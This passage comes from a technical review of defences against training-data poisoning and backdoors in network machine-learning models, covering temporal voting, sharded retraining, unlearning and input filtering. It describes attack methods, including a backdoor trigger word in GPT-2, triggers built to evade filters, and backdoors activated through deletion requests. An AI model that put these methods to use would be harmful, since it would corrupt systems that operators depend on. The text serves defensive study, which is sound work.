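In a staged release, the operator first deploys the new model in a small part of the network. This can expose an obvious failure, such as a steering model that sends too many phones to one cell, before it affects every user. A staged release is much less effective against an attack that targets a specific location. If the operator picks 5 of 100 cells at random for the trial, there is a 95% chance that they don't include the attacker's target.

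Monitoring continues after full release and can reveal availability attacks, though NIST notes that detecting an attack then may be less desirable than preventing it during training. Monitoring, like a performance trigger, is less useful for intrusion detectors because they often lack confirmed labels.

### Limiting attacks by time

Many defences assume a limit on the number of poisoned samples. Wang and Feizi note that this limit is often very low, for example 0.1% of the data, and that an attacker may be able to send far more. They instead consider how long the attacker was active. In their threat model, the attacker can add any number of samples and remove any number of clean ones, but cannot set a sample's date directly.

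They use two measures. Earliness is how far back the attack began, counted from the end of data collection. Duration is the time between the first and last poisoned samples. If $t_{\text{end}}$ is the last period of data collection and $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ are the first and last periods with poisoned samples, then

$$\text{earliness}=t_{\text{end}}-t_{\min}+1, \qquad \text{duration}=t_{\max}-t_{\min}+1.$$

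Suppose data collection ends in December and the attacker poisoned samples from March to May. The attack's earliness, counted from its start to the end of data collection, is ten months, and its duration is three months. Removing a clean sample also counts as poisoning, so an attacker who blocks a sample and sends it again later has poisoned the data on both dates.

A sample's date can be when a user created it, when a website published it or when the operator first saw it. A network would do best to use the time it received the sample, because an attacker could put a false date in a phone's report.

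### Temporal aggregation

Temporal aggregation, Wang and Feizi's defence, classifies each input by majority vote among the latest $k$ models. The operator trains one new model in each period, using the last $n$ periods of data. An attack that started recently can have affected only the newest of these models.

For example, suppose an operator trains one intrusion detector per month on that month's data alone, so $n=1$, and the latest seven detectors vote. The table shows their votes on a malicious connection, where M means "malicious" and B means "benign". The attacker makes every affected detector vote "benign".

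| Poisoned months | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | M | M | B | M | M | M | M | Malicious, 6 to 1 |
| 6 and 7 | M | M | B | M | M | B | B | Malicious, 4 to 3 |
| 5 to 7 | M | M | B | M | B | B | B | Benign, 4 to 3 |

The operator can be sure, without knowing how the attack works, that an attack with an earliness of up to two months cannot change this answer. Nor can an attack with a duration of up to two months, because it affects at most two of the seven models.

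Longer training windows weaken the protection against short attacks. If each model used two months of data, each poisoned month would affect two models, and a two-month attack could affect three. In general, if each model uses $n$ periods of data, an attack lasting $\tau$ periods can affect up to $\tau+n-1$ models. An attack that began $\tau$ periods ago can affect only the latest $\tau$ models, whatever $n$ is.

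The calculation also works if the data may already be poisoned. A 6-to-1 vote then means no attack of two months or less could have changed the answer that clean data would have given. It does not rule out a longer attack, which could have affected most of the models.

### Protection and accuracy on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published over 71 months and divided into 41 categories. They updated the classifier monthly and tested it on the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months, using only models trained on months before the one being tested. They assumed that the headlines were clean and used the votes to calculate which answers an attacker could not have changed, without carrying out any attacks.

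With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the method guaranteed the answers for what the paper calls a sizable share of the headlines. The guarantee covered attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. It could hardly extend further, because 12 poisoned models out of 24 would be enough to tie the vote.

Wang and Feizi describe the loss of accuracy as minimal but show it only in graphs. Their baseline, a single model trained on the latest month, classified 54.09% of headlines correctly. Adding more voting models improved protection but slightly reduced accuracy, because the extra models were trained on older data.

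The average hides large differences between categories. Training a single model on the latest 12 months of data instead of the latest month reduced overall accuracy only to 53.15%, but accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, while accuracy on travel rose from 52.30% to 62.26%. Including old models in a vote could similarly help with some subjects and do great harm with others.

Relying on a vote among models trained in different months could be a serious problem in a network that changes suddenly. If 24 monthly models vote and only those trained after the change give the right answer, they take 13 months to form a majority. The vote resists a recent attack because recently trained models are a minority, but this also makes it slow to follow a real change. An operator who reconfigures the network could discard the old models, but would also lose their protection.

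Shorter periods make the vote react faster. With 24 daily models, a majority could adapt in 13 days, but the vote would protect against at most about 11 days of poisoning. Neither shorter nor longer periods stop gradual poisoning that lasts long enough to affect most of the models.

### Update methods that suit temporal aggregation

The method works best when each model depends only on its own window of data. The table shows how other update methods affect the two guarantees. It is based on Wang and Feizi's argument, not on tests of each method.

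| How the operator trains each voting model | Limit on earliness | Limit on duration |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch on a short window | Works | Works |
| Transfer learning from the same clean outside model | Works | Works |
| From scratch on all past data | Works | Fails |
| Fine-tuning the previous model | Works | Fails |

With fine-tuning, an attack still cannot affect models trained before it began. However, neither fine-tuning nor training on all past data limits how long the effects last, because one poisoned month can influence every later model.

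Wang and Feizi used transfer learning in their tests. A frozen language model turned each headline into 768 numbers, and they trained a new final layer for each month. If someone had planted a backdoor in the frozen model, all the voters would have shared it.

Random forests also suit the method, because operators normally rebuild them from scratch. But if the current models label the data for the next model, a short attack can continue through those labels, and the limit on duration no longer holds.

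Training takes little extra computation, because the operator still trains only one model per period. Running the system can take more computation, since it must produce $k$ answers for every input. The increase is small if the models share their frozen layers and differ only in the last layer.

### Grouping samples by risk

Other voting defences divide the data by sample instead of by date. Many assign samples at random or with a hash function, which spreads them evenly across the models. If each sample goes to only one of 33 models and all 33 agree, 16 poisoned samples cannot change the answer. But an attacker with 1,000 samples could poison the training data of every model. Some of these methods also need more than 1,000 models to give useful guarantees.

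Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, estimate the risk of each sample before dividing the samples among several models that vote. A sample gets one point for each of three warning signs, which are based on its distance from the boundary between the classes, its distances from neighbours in each class, and its distances from the two class centres. The most successful version sends all the samples with the highest score to one model and spreads the rest evenly among the others. The suspicious samples can then corrupt that one model, but the others stay mostly clean.

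The researchers tested the method on two small tabular datasets, Spambase (spam emails) and Musk2 (molecules). The attacker changed between 2% and 11% of the labels to lower the model's recall on one class, which is the share of that class that the model finds. The table compares average recall with no defence and with a defence that was told exactly which samples were poisoned.

| Treatment of the poisoned samples | Spambase | Musk2 |
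|---|---|---|
| Removed before training one model | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| All sent to one model in a vote | 0.845 | 0.722 |
| No defence, one model | 0.804 | 0.793 |

On the Musk2 data set, the vote did worse than no defence, even with perfect information. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the data set's small size and to poisoning concentrated in a few regions, which left some models with too little data about those regions.

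On Spambase, with estimated risk instead of perfect information, the best version improved recall by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.014 for an ordinary hash-based vote. Its gain rose to 0.047 when at least 6% of the data were poisoned, but with 5% or less, the risk-based versions were slightly worse on average than an undefended model.

Bena and colleagues also set the risk thresholds separately for each of the two attacks they tested, so an operator who does not know which attack to expect may get less benefit. Their tests did not cover backdoors, network traffic or repeated updates. Under drift, the method might misclassify new traffic as poisoned and send it all to one model. The other models, which learned older patterns, would then outvote that model.

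### Certified limits on adaptive attacks

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (*Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, 2025) calculate a limit on the long-run average damage that an attacker can cause by adapting to an online learner. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the model, that each new sample comes from the attacker with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, and that every poisoned sample lies within a fixed set of allowed values. They also assume that the distribution of clean data does not change, so the result does not cover drift.

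Let $\theta$ be the model's current parameters, $\theta'$ its parameters after one more sample, and $\ell(\theta)$ the loss that the attacker wants to increase. For any function $\lambda$, the long-run average loss is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(\theta')\right]-\lambda(\theta)+\ell(\theta)\right\},$$

where $z$ is the attacker's sample and the average $\mathbb{E}$ includes the chance that the next sample is clean. The function $\lambda$ acts like a balance of stored damage. An attacker can accept a small loss now to prepare a larger one later, but this raises the balance, and the formula counts the increase. Over a long time, increases and decreases in the balance cancel out, so only the actual loss remains. The difficulty is to find a $\lambda$ that gives a useful limit.

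For example, suppose a model estimates an average whose true value is 0, and each new sample moves the estimate 1% of the way towards that sample. Clean samples have a variance of 1. The attacker supplies 5% of the samples and can send any value from -10 to 10. If $\lambda(\theta)=a\theta^2$, the best choice of $a$ gives an upper bound of about 0.30 on the average squared error. An attacker who always sends 10 causes an average squared error of about 0.28, so an attacker who adapts to the model could increase the error very little beyond that.

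An attacker who supplies all the data can shift Kloft and Laskov's detector without limit, because it has no fixed range of allowed values. The same attacker could move this estimate only to 10, the top of its allowed range. However, if the true average moved beyond 10, a model that rejected everything outside the range could not follow it.

Bose and colleagues worked out such limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers that learn online, from one sample at a time. The classifier setting would also describe a model that keeps adjusting only its last layer. They did not extend the calculation to deep networks in which every layer changes.

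The experiments on estimating averages used artificial data. Those on classification used pairs of classes from three image collections, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Under three kinds of attack, the measured loss always stayed below the calculated limit. Another experiment used the public HelpSteer data set to test a linear model that predicts how people would score a language model's answers. None of the data came from a communication network.

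The calculations can help an operator choose how fast a model learns and how strongly it penalises large parameters. Bose and colleagues chose these settings using related clean tasks, such as telling other pairs of digits apart, and a network operator would need comparable clean data. Their image tests measured loss on ordinary inputs, so a low limit on that loss would not rule out a backdoor. The formula could in principle use inputs with a trigger, but the operator would have to know which inputs to include.

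Bose and colleagues describe Wang and Feizi's attacker as static, because the attacker changes the data without responding to training. But the temporal guarantee also seems to cover an adaptive attacker whose changes all fall within the permitted period, because it holds for every change to the data in that period, including changes chosen after watching earlier models.

### Official guidance on retraining

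Official documents recommend checks on training data but give less guidance on how to update a model. NIST's mitigations for availability poisoning include cleaning the data, monitoring accuracy, and training several models and combining their predictions by vote. These mitigations do not distinguish between retraining from scratch and fine-tuning. In describing targeted attacks, NIST mentions that researchers have designed poisoned samples for fine-tuning and end-to-end learning.

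The O-RAN Alliance (2026), the industry group behind the O-RAN design, lists data sanitisation, poisoning prevention, model ensembles and "Model agility via retraining" among its security controls for AI. It does not specify a retraining method. Although retraining is listed as a control, NIST's example of industrial detectors shows that it can also help an attacker. In its previous annual update, the O-RAN Alliance (2025) reported a new requirement for the near-real-time controller to validate inputs from base stations. This could stop malformed messages, but a false reading can still have a valid format.

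3GPP (2022), which develops mobile-network standards, made poisoning one of two key issues in a draft on the security of AI in radio networks. The draft's contents page had only a blank template where solutions would go. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has since published *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) and a version of the O-RAN Alliance's threat model, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025).

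## Recovering after poisoning is found

Checks before deployment will miss some poisoned updates, so an operator also needs a way to repair a model already in service. Suppose an operator finds a backdoor in version 20 of an intrusion detector and learns from its records that an attacker began adding poisoned samples in update 12. Each update added 10,000 new samples, and the attacker supplied 100 of them in each update from 12 to 20. Those nine updates therefore contain 900 poisoned samples out of 90,000.

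The table compares four ways to recover.

| Method | What the operator must have stored | If some of the poison goes unidentified | What drift costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to version 11 | Version 11 and the code for its features | No harm, if the start date is right | Everything learned since update 11 |
| Retrain from scratch without the suspect data | Past data, with the date and origin of each sample and label | The new model can learn the backdoor again | Little if only the poisoned samples go, a lot if all nine updates go |
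| Fine-tune version 20 on clean data | Version 20 and enough clean data | Missed samples reinforce the backdoor, which may survive anyway | Little |
| Approximate unlearning, which tries to remove the data's effect without full retraining | Version 20, the known poisoned samples and usually the remaining data | Most methods fail, but a few can still work | Little, though ordinary accuracy may fall |

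### Rolling back to version 11

Version 11 predates the attack, so putting it back into service removes the backdoor without retraining. *Learn to Unlearn* (2023), a survey of ways to remove data from trained models, describes stored versions as a way to revert quickly. The operator also needs the code that calculated version 11's features, because the model may give wrong results on current traffic if those calculations have changed.

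The operator only needs to find the date when the attack began, not the individual poisoned samples. If the trigger is known, the operator can test it on every stored version of the model and find the earliest one that responds. This can give too late a date, because the first poisoned samples may have been too few to have a visible effect, and gradual poisoning has no clear starting point. Going back a few more versions gives a safety margin but loses more of what the model learned recently.

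The next scheduled update could also undo the rollback. If the operator trains on a window of five updates, version 21 uses data from updates 17 to 21. Even if the attacker has stopped, 400 of those 50,000 samples (0.8%) are poisoned. The operator therefore has to remove the suspect data from the training window as well as replace the model.

How much a rollback hurts performance depends on what has changed since update 11. On Puffer, an old version of Fugu kept working well for years. But if the operator had added a cell at update 15, as Yu and colleagues did on their O-RAN testbed, version 11 would have been trained without any data from that cell. In that case, rollback is best used as a stopgap while the operator prepares a better replacement.

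### Retraining on cleaned data

Retraining from scratch can produce an up-to-date replacement, but the operator has to decide how much data to delete. Deleting everything from updates 12 to 20 is the safest choice. It leaves 110,000 of the 200,000 samples, none newer than update 11, so the new model would be no more up to date on current traffic than version 11.

Another option is to delete everything the attacker's machines sent. If those machines also sent 300 ordinary samples per update, the operator would delete 3,600 samples in total, or 1.8% of the data, without judging each one. This requires a record of each sample's source, and it fails if the attacker used other machines the operator has not identified. Any labels that versions 12 to 20 produced also need replacing, since they can pass on the backdoor.

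If the operator deletes only the samples that look poisoned, it has to find nearly all of the poisoned ones. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* by putting a small white patch on 1% of the training images and giving all of those images the same label. They then revealed a random 10% to 100% of the poisoned images to each repair method. Retraining from scratch without the revealed images brought no improvement when they revealed less than 80% of the poisoned images.

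The same could happen to the intrusion detector. If the operator found 720 of the 900 poisoned samples, the remaining 180 would make up 0.09% of the cleaned data. Severi and colleagues' backdoors in traffic classifiers could succeed with about that share of the data poisoned.

Ordinary labelling errors are easier to recover from than poisoning. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, retraining worked steadily better as they revealed more of the wrong labels.

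An operator who fine-tunes the model at each update can also start from version 11 and repeat updates 12 to 20 with cleaned data. This takes nine rounds of training instead of 20, but any poison left in the data will still get into the model again. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) uses a saved checkpoint in a similar way, but its checkpoint comes from a training run that already included the unwanted data. The method adds random noise to the model to hide that data's remaining influence. Version 11 needs no such noise if the attack did begin in update 12.

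### Sharded retraining

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to train models so that deleting data later requires less retraining. The method, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each. The models vote on every input. If someone deletes a sample, only the model trained on the shard that contained it needs retraining.

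The system divides each shard into slices. It trains on the first slice, then continues on the first two, and so on, saving the model's parameters before it adds each slice. To delete a sample, it goes back to the parameters saved before that sample's slice was added and continues training from there without the sample. Decision trees benefit from sharding but not from slicing.

If $K$ samples are scattered at random over $S$ equal shards of a data set of size $N$, and the operator deletes them all in one batch, the expected number of samples to retrain on is

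$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac1S\right)^K\right]-K.$$

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a given shard contains at least one deleted sample. With 20 shards, the savings disappear quickly:

| Samples to delete | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 900 | Almost 100% |

Bourtoule and colleagues designed the method to handle people's requests that a company delete their personal data, and they explicitly excluded poisoning. They expected about one request per million samples. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining after eight deletions from a data set of shopping records, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast after 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among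 the top five.

Random shards would therefore hardly help with 900 poisoned samples. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting samples that are likely to need deletion in the same shard. An operator could do this by giving each region of the network its own shard. If all the poison came from one region, the operator would retrain only one of the 20 models, or leave that model out of the vote. Leaving it out would also remove the effect of poisoned samples that nobody had identified. But each model would be trained on data from only one region, so the vote might be less accurate.

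If slices followed the order of the updates, the operator could restart from the parameters saved after slice 11. Later steps train on more data, so repeating steps 12 to 20 would still take 69% of the work of training all 20, assuming every step makes the same number of passes through its data.

Voting works for a detector that chooses between "benign" and "malicious", but not for a model that forecasts load or throughput. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) describes this problem in applying SISA to database models and presents other ways to combine the models' outputs, such as adding them up. For a throughput forecast, the median of the models' predictions would be a natural choice, because a few poisoned models could not move it far.

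### Repairing the current model when all the poison is known

Fine-tuning version 20 on clean data would keep what it has learned since update 11, but the backdoor may survive. Approximate unlearning methods are meant to remove it more reliably, usually by also using the poisoned samples to work out what needs to change.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods, including plain fine-tuning, in conditions that favoured the defender. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned samples and could use 10% of the computation of the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive.

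They used four attacks. For the image classifier, they used gradient matching to make it misclassify chosen images, and another attack to lower its overall accuracy. For the language model, they planted a backdoor that a particular word in the review activates. The fourth attack does no visible harm and serves as a test of whether the model has forgotten the data. The researchers add random noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to some training inputs and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they calculate

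$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's error with respect to the original input. If the model has no trace of the noise, $I$ averages zero. A higher average means that some influence remains. An operator could run the same test on an unlearning method before relying on it.

The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after the attack on overall accuracy, in percent.

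| Repair method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| Fine-tuning only the last layers | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Retraining from scratch | 89.24 | 89.24 | 89.24 |

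SCRUB trains the model to change its answers on the poisoned samples and keep them similar on the rest. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training steps for the poisoned samples. Here it reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, which is what random guessing would achieve.

Plain fine-tuning came within 1.5 to 2.6 points of retraining from scratch, but it typically failed against gradient matching and the noise test, even when ordinary accuracy was good. No method matched retraining from scratch against every attack, and success with one type of model often did not carry over to the other. For example, gradient ascent reduced the effect of gradient matching on the image classifier but brought no similar improvement on GPT-2.

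In tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, SCRUB regained up to 14.5 points after the attack on overall accuracy, so their statement that it "completely fails" against that attack is too strong. Their broader conclusion still holds, because SCRUB failed against the targeted attack.

Experiments on simpler models support two proposed explanations for why poisoning is hard to undo. The first is that poisoned samples change a model more than the same number of ordinary samples do, so undoing the change takes more training steps. The second is that the change is almost perpendicular to the direction in which clean data push the model, so training on clean data hardly reverses it. The second explanation matches the linear model of how backdoors survive clean updates.

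Other tests have given mixed results. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the defender knew exactly which data were poisoned, and found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved accuracy when removing 2,500 wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images, but not when removing 5,000.

Approximate unlearning is mainly a way to avoid retraining very large models. Network models are often small and quick to train from scratch, as on Yu and colleagues' testbed. An operator with clean data and a complete list of the poisoned samples therefore has little reason not to retrain from scratch.

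### Unlearning when only some of the poison is known

Approximate unlearning is more useful when the operator has found only a few of the poisoned samples, because some methods can then work better than retraining from scratch. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) estimates how important each model parameter is for the known poisoned samples and for the rest of the data. It then shrinks the parameters that are much more important for the known poisoned samples. Undiscovered samples with the same trigger probably rely on the same parameters, so shrinking them can weaken the effect of those samples too.

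In Goel and colleagues' experiments, SSD removed the backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but ordinary accuracy fell by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100. SSD did nothing to undo the effect of the swapped labels. They found that a few parameters were far more important for the backdoor than for ordinary images, whereas the effect of the swapped labels was spread across more parameters.

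SCRUB also worked well with few known samples on medical scans that had only two possible labels, where moving away from the wrong label always leads to the right one. This advantage might apply to an intrusion detector that labels traffic as benign or malicious, but not to a steering model that chooses among many cells.

These experiments assume the known samples are a random selection of the poison. An operator who finds them with an outlier filter would mostly find the unusual ones, so a method that worked in these tests could still miss subtler samples. The operator also has to choose how strongly to apply the method without knowing the trigger. Goel and colleagues chose the strength by giving equal weight to ordinary accuracy and to how many known poisoned samples changed class.

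Newer methods try to reduce the damage to accuracy or handle more kinds of poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) modified SSD to be less sensitive to outliers and cut its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) adds new parameters to the model, trains it so that the effect of the remaining corrupted samples collects in them, and then removes those parameters. Its developers say that it works across different types of corruption and shares of identified samples without separate tuning.

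Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attacker who plants a backdoor along with samples that cancel it out. The model looks safe until the attacker requests that those samples be deleted, which activates the backdoor. Operators should therefore retest the model after honouring deletion requests. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes another attack that increases the error of approximate unlearning until the system has to retrain fully, which wastes computing time.

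Most of this evidence comes from images and text. *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) applies unlearning to poisoned network data, but its model identifies which websites people visit through an anonymous network. That task is quite different from repairing an intrusion detector or a steering xApp after many updates.

### Backdoored xApps from a vendor

An operator who buys a trained xApp may be unable to use any of these methods. The vendor has the training data, so the operator cannot retrain the model. If the operator can run the xApp but not inspect or change it, fine-tuning and unlearning are impossible too. And if the backdoor was there from the start, the operator has no clean earlier version to restore.

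*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) proposes cleaning the xApp's inputs instead of repairing the model. It considers xApps trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The attacker poisons this training and later adds a trigger to the live measurements, which makes the xApp take a harmful action.

The operator first runs the xApp in a trusted, trigger-free test cell and records its inputs. Each input contains 160 numbers, from eight measurements, such as signal strength and data rate, taken at 20 successive times. Like the detector in *Antidote*, ORAN-DEFEND uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns in normal data. ORAN-DEFEND keeps the 20 strongest.

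In live use, it replaces each input $s$ with the closest input that these patterns can produce:

$$\hat s=\mu+UU^\top(s-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average clean input and the columns of $U$ are the patterns. The xApp receives only $\hat s$. The system also raises an alarm if the distance between $s$ and $\hat s$ is larger than it is for 99% of the clean recordings.

For example, suppose there are only two measurements that are always equal in normal operation. If the true input is $(2,2)$ and a trigger changes it to $(3,1)$, the closest normal input is $(2,2)$, so the filter removes the trigger completely. But if the trigger changes the input to $(1,1)$, the changed input looks normal, and the filter lets it through without an alarm.

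Uddin and colleagues tested four backdoor attacks on 16,482 recorded inputs from Colosseum, a large network emulator. When the trigger lay entirely outside the normal patterns, the filter restored all of the lost performance, and the alarm separated clean inputs from triggered ones almost perfectly. This result was nearly guaranteed, because they built the triggers to be exactly what the filter removes.

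In a further experiment, the attacker could change the measurements without this restriction. The table shows how much of the lost performance each defence restored. An autoencoder trained on clean inputs served as an alternative filter.

| Attack | Share of the trigger outside the normal patterns | Restored by ORAN-DEFEND | Restored by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
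| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The autoencoder did much better, but the test was easy. The xApp could only maintain service quality or degrade it, and maintaining it appears to have been the right choice every time. A filter that erased most of the useful information in the measurements might therefore have scored just as well. Nearly all the measured harm also came from a fixed penalty that the researchers applied to the degrading action, and little harm remained when they set the penalty to zero. A traffic-steering xApp must choose among many cells, so small errors in its inputs could matter much more.

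The defence also depends on clean recordings. When 10% of the recorded inputs contained the unrestricted trigger, ORAN-DEFEND's recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the filter had learned the trigger as a normal pattern. As with any trusted data set, the operator would need new recordings after a major network change. Taking them from live traffic would give the attacker a chance to influence them. Recording in a test cell would be safer, but may not capture the full range of normal conditions.

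The backdoor stays in the xApp even when the filter works, so an attacker could use it again if the filter fails or is removed. An operator who cannot get a clean replacement from another vendor could record the xApp's decisions in the trusted test cell and try training a new model to copy them. The copy should not inherit the backdoor if the recordings contain no trigger. Nobody appears to have tested this on an O-RAN xApp, and the copy might perform poorly in conditions that the test cell did not cover.
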